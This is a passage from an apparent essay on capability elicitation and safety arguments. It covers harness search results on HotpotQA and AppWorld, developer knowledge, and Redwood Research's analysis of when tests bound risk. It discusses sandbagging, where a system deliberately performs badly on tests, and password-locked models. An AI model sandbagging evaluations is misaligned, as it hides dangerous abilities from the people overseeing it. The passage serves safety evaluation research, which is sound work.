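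For a dangerous ability, this can be a large improvement or almost none, depending on whether an attacker can make many attempts. An attacker who can easily check each result, for example by seeing whether a program breaks into a computer, may need only one success in 64 attempts. A tester can find such an ability by running the test more times. An attacker who gets one chance needs a reliable system, so the better harness matters.

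The search did open up new tasks when the system could gather information. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the original harness repeated the user's question as its second search query. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, it never retrieved the page on him in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122. Even so, on the hardest tasks none of the improved harnesses beat the original harness with a larger model or more reasoning. The table gives the percentage of hard tasks each system solved at least once in 128 attempts. The last column uses the original harness with a larger model on HotpotQA, and with higher reasoning effort on AppWorld, a test of work with simulated apps.

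| Hard tasks | Original harness | Two improved harnesses | Larger model or more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7 | 70.7 and 73.2 | 78.1 |
| AppWorld | 82.5 | 88.9 and 92.1 | 92.1 |

In one search on HotpotQA, all 40 candidate harnesses stayed below the larger model on the hard questions. Kim and colleagues used only a few models and one search method, so a better search might find better harnesses. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites another finding that harness search does not reliably beat repeated attempts with the same budget. It also warns that some studies search for harnesses and report final scores on the same benchmark, which makes a general improvement hard to distinguish from overfitting.

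These methods may work less well on an unfamiliar system. Lee and colleagues started their text classification search from harnesses that people had already built for language models, and a new kind of system would have no such collection. The search also relied on reading transcripts. When the agent saw only scores and code, its best harness reached 41.3% on the classification tasks, compared with 56.7% when it saw full transcripts. A language model can read another language model's transcript, but a robot policy's record is mostly long lists of joint angles, so the search might do little better with that record than it did without transcripts.

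The methods also need scored tasks, and the search favors whatever those tasks reward. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the gains from four rounds of automated improvement on three research tasks carried over to similar tasks and to another model, but not clearly to unrelated kinds of task. According to *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), improving a harness still takes substantial human expertise in each field.

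Simpler automation might be enough for systems with only a few settings. Suppose a policy accepts ten useful values of a target return, has two memory options and allows five amounts of search. A program can test all 100 combinations without any information about what the settings do. But someone has to know that these settings exist, and the developer is the most likely to know.

### What developers know and want to find

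A developer already knows something about a new training regime because it chose the data and rewards, and it has a strong financial reason to find out what its system can do. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-5.6 Sol played unfamiliar games far better when the harness preserved its private reasoning. Its prompting guide for the later GPT-6.2 family includes prompts that address behaviours OpenAI has seen in those models. The guide also tells developers that the new models place one type of instruction after the user's input. An evaluator would be unlikely to guess details like these.

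This objection is strong for abilities that customers pay for, such as programming, but weaker for abilities that nobody wants to sell. A company gains little from learning that its model can help with a biological weapon, and the discovery could delay a release. Companies will find some dangerous abilities anyway because they overlap with useful ones, as finding security flaws overlaps with writing good code. Others need special tests that a company runs only because of a policy or a regulator's request.

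Policies can correct for under-elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's commitment to use fine-tuning, prompt optimisation and multi-agent set-ups, and to match the resources of the attackers it is worried about. The paper rated the developer 75% on this point, partly because the policy did not specify how much computation it would use for fine-tuning.

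Knowing how a system was trained also doesn't tell a developer everything the training produced. Bowman compares a company that pays for a larger language model to someone "buying a mystery box", because the company can expect valuable new abilities but can't say which ones. OpenAI knew more about GPT-3 than anyone else did, yet its customers found step-by-step prompting first. A developer's advantage would be greatest where elicitation depends on a fact it wrote down, such as the units of an input, and much smaller where the ability surprises everyone. Outside evaluators, who often don't receive even the written facts, would be worse off in both cases.

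### Systems that find their own best conditions

Reasoning models now do unprompted much of what testers used to elicit with prompts. In an example from Pushkin and colleagues, someone mixes two fruit drinks, spills a litre of one, and asks how much water remains. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematical reasoning, worked through the steps without being asked and correctly answered 15 litres. Llama 3.1, which had no special training for reasoning, wrote "16 liters" at once, then calculated 15, but kept going and returned to 16. They picked this problem to show the difference, but it illustrates why a plain question now works better than it did in 2020.

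Something similar has happened with harnesses. Wang and Huang argue that a large model already keeps track of when its memory is nearly full and whether it has really finished, while a small model needs software for this. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that was trained to edit its own harness while solving tasks. On text classification, it did about as well as Meta-Harness, which relies on a much stronger outside model. If future systems can all do this, the tester may have little left to elicit.

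Developers had to train this skill into the models, though, and it is most reliable on the kinds of task the training covered. A new kind of system would have it only if its developer had trained for it. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent had a comparable skill, improving over several attempts at the same task, but a tester could accidentally disable the skill by clearing the agent's memory. Even a capable system cannot make up for everything its test conditions take away. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest reasoning models, still scored 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness.

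A system that controls its own performance could also deliberately perform badly, which testers call sandbagging. The more a test relies on the system to bring out its own abilities, the more the result depends on whether the system is trying to do well.

### What a safety argument has to assume

A developer who wants to show that a system is safe needs an upper limit on what it can do, but elicitation by itself gives only a lower limit. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines what else has to be true before a developer can treat the result as an upper limit.

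To assess the risk of misuse, the developer hires a team to play the attackers and argues that the team is at least as capable as real attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for and are likely to be more skilled. The argument holds only while the available methods stay the same. No team can find everything that the research community will discover later, and after a change of paradigm there would probably be a great deal left to discover.

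The other part concerns the system itself, which might do better in real use than in the test. For a language model, the developer can test a version trained to comply with every request, and then has to defend three claims:

- The developer has listed all the plausible reasons why the model might underperform in the test.
- The training to comply has removed most of them.
- The ones that remain are unlikely.

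Redwood Research's own list, written with language models in mind and not presented as complete, includes sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, and a habit of imitating people where another approach would work better. None of these entries covers a policy that plays badly because the tester asked for a low return, and training that policy to comply would not help. The first claim is therefore the hardest to defend for a new kind of system, because it requires knowledge that testers have not yet gathered.

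A developer who fine-tunes the system for the dangerous task instead needs to show that any underperformance on the test tasks would also occur on the training tasks, that training would penalise it, and that the penalty would remove it. Training on human demonstrations can fail to remove underperformance. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might do worse than one that used its own methods. The problem would probably be greater for systems that never learned to imitate people.

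Redwood Research also describes an ability that fine-tuning might not bring out. Suppose a model learns during use by updating an internal memory, and its developer trains it on tasks that last a few days. The model might also be able to keep learning for a month. The developer never trained it to do this, and may be unable to, because the usual methods for training such models become unreliable over very long sequences. Researchers could not easily test their elicitation method either. Greenblatt and colleagues could test theirs on password-locked models because entering the password showed them the full performance, but here nobody would know what full performance looks like.

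Developers can use other evidence, but a new paradigm would weaken some of it. Sandbagging or ordinary bad elicitation can show up as a score well below the trend from earlier models, or as a model failing easy questions while answering hard ones. The first system of a new kind would have no comparable earlier models, and testers would not yet know which tasks should be easy for it.

The last step in the argument, from test tasks to real harm, can underestimate or overestimate risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear which of these errors chemical and biological evaluations make, partly because they usually test single tools and not the whole process of making a weapon. A system that scores above a threshold may still be of little use to an attacker, so some systems that testers clear after poor elicitation would have done no harm.

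Redwood Research accepts simplifications that the developer states openly, and does not conclude that developers must settle all of this before they release anything. It suggests leaving a safety margin and repeating the tests as methods improve. In the invented example, monthly tests with a 10-point margin would catch the unfamiliar system in the second month. The developer could then restrict access if it still had sole control of the weights, but it could not take back weights it had published on the first day.
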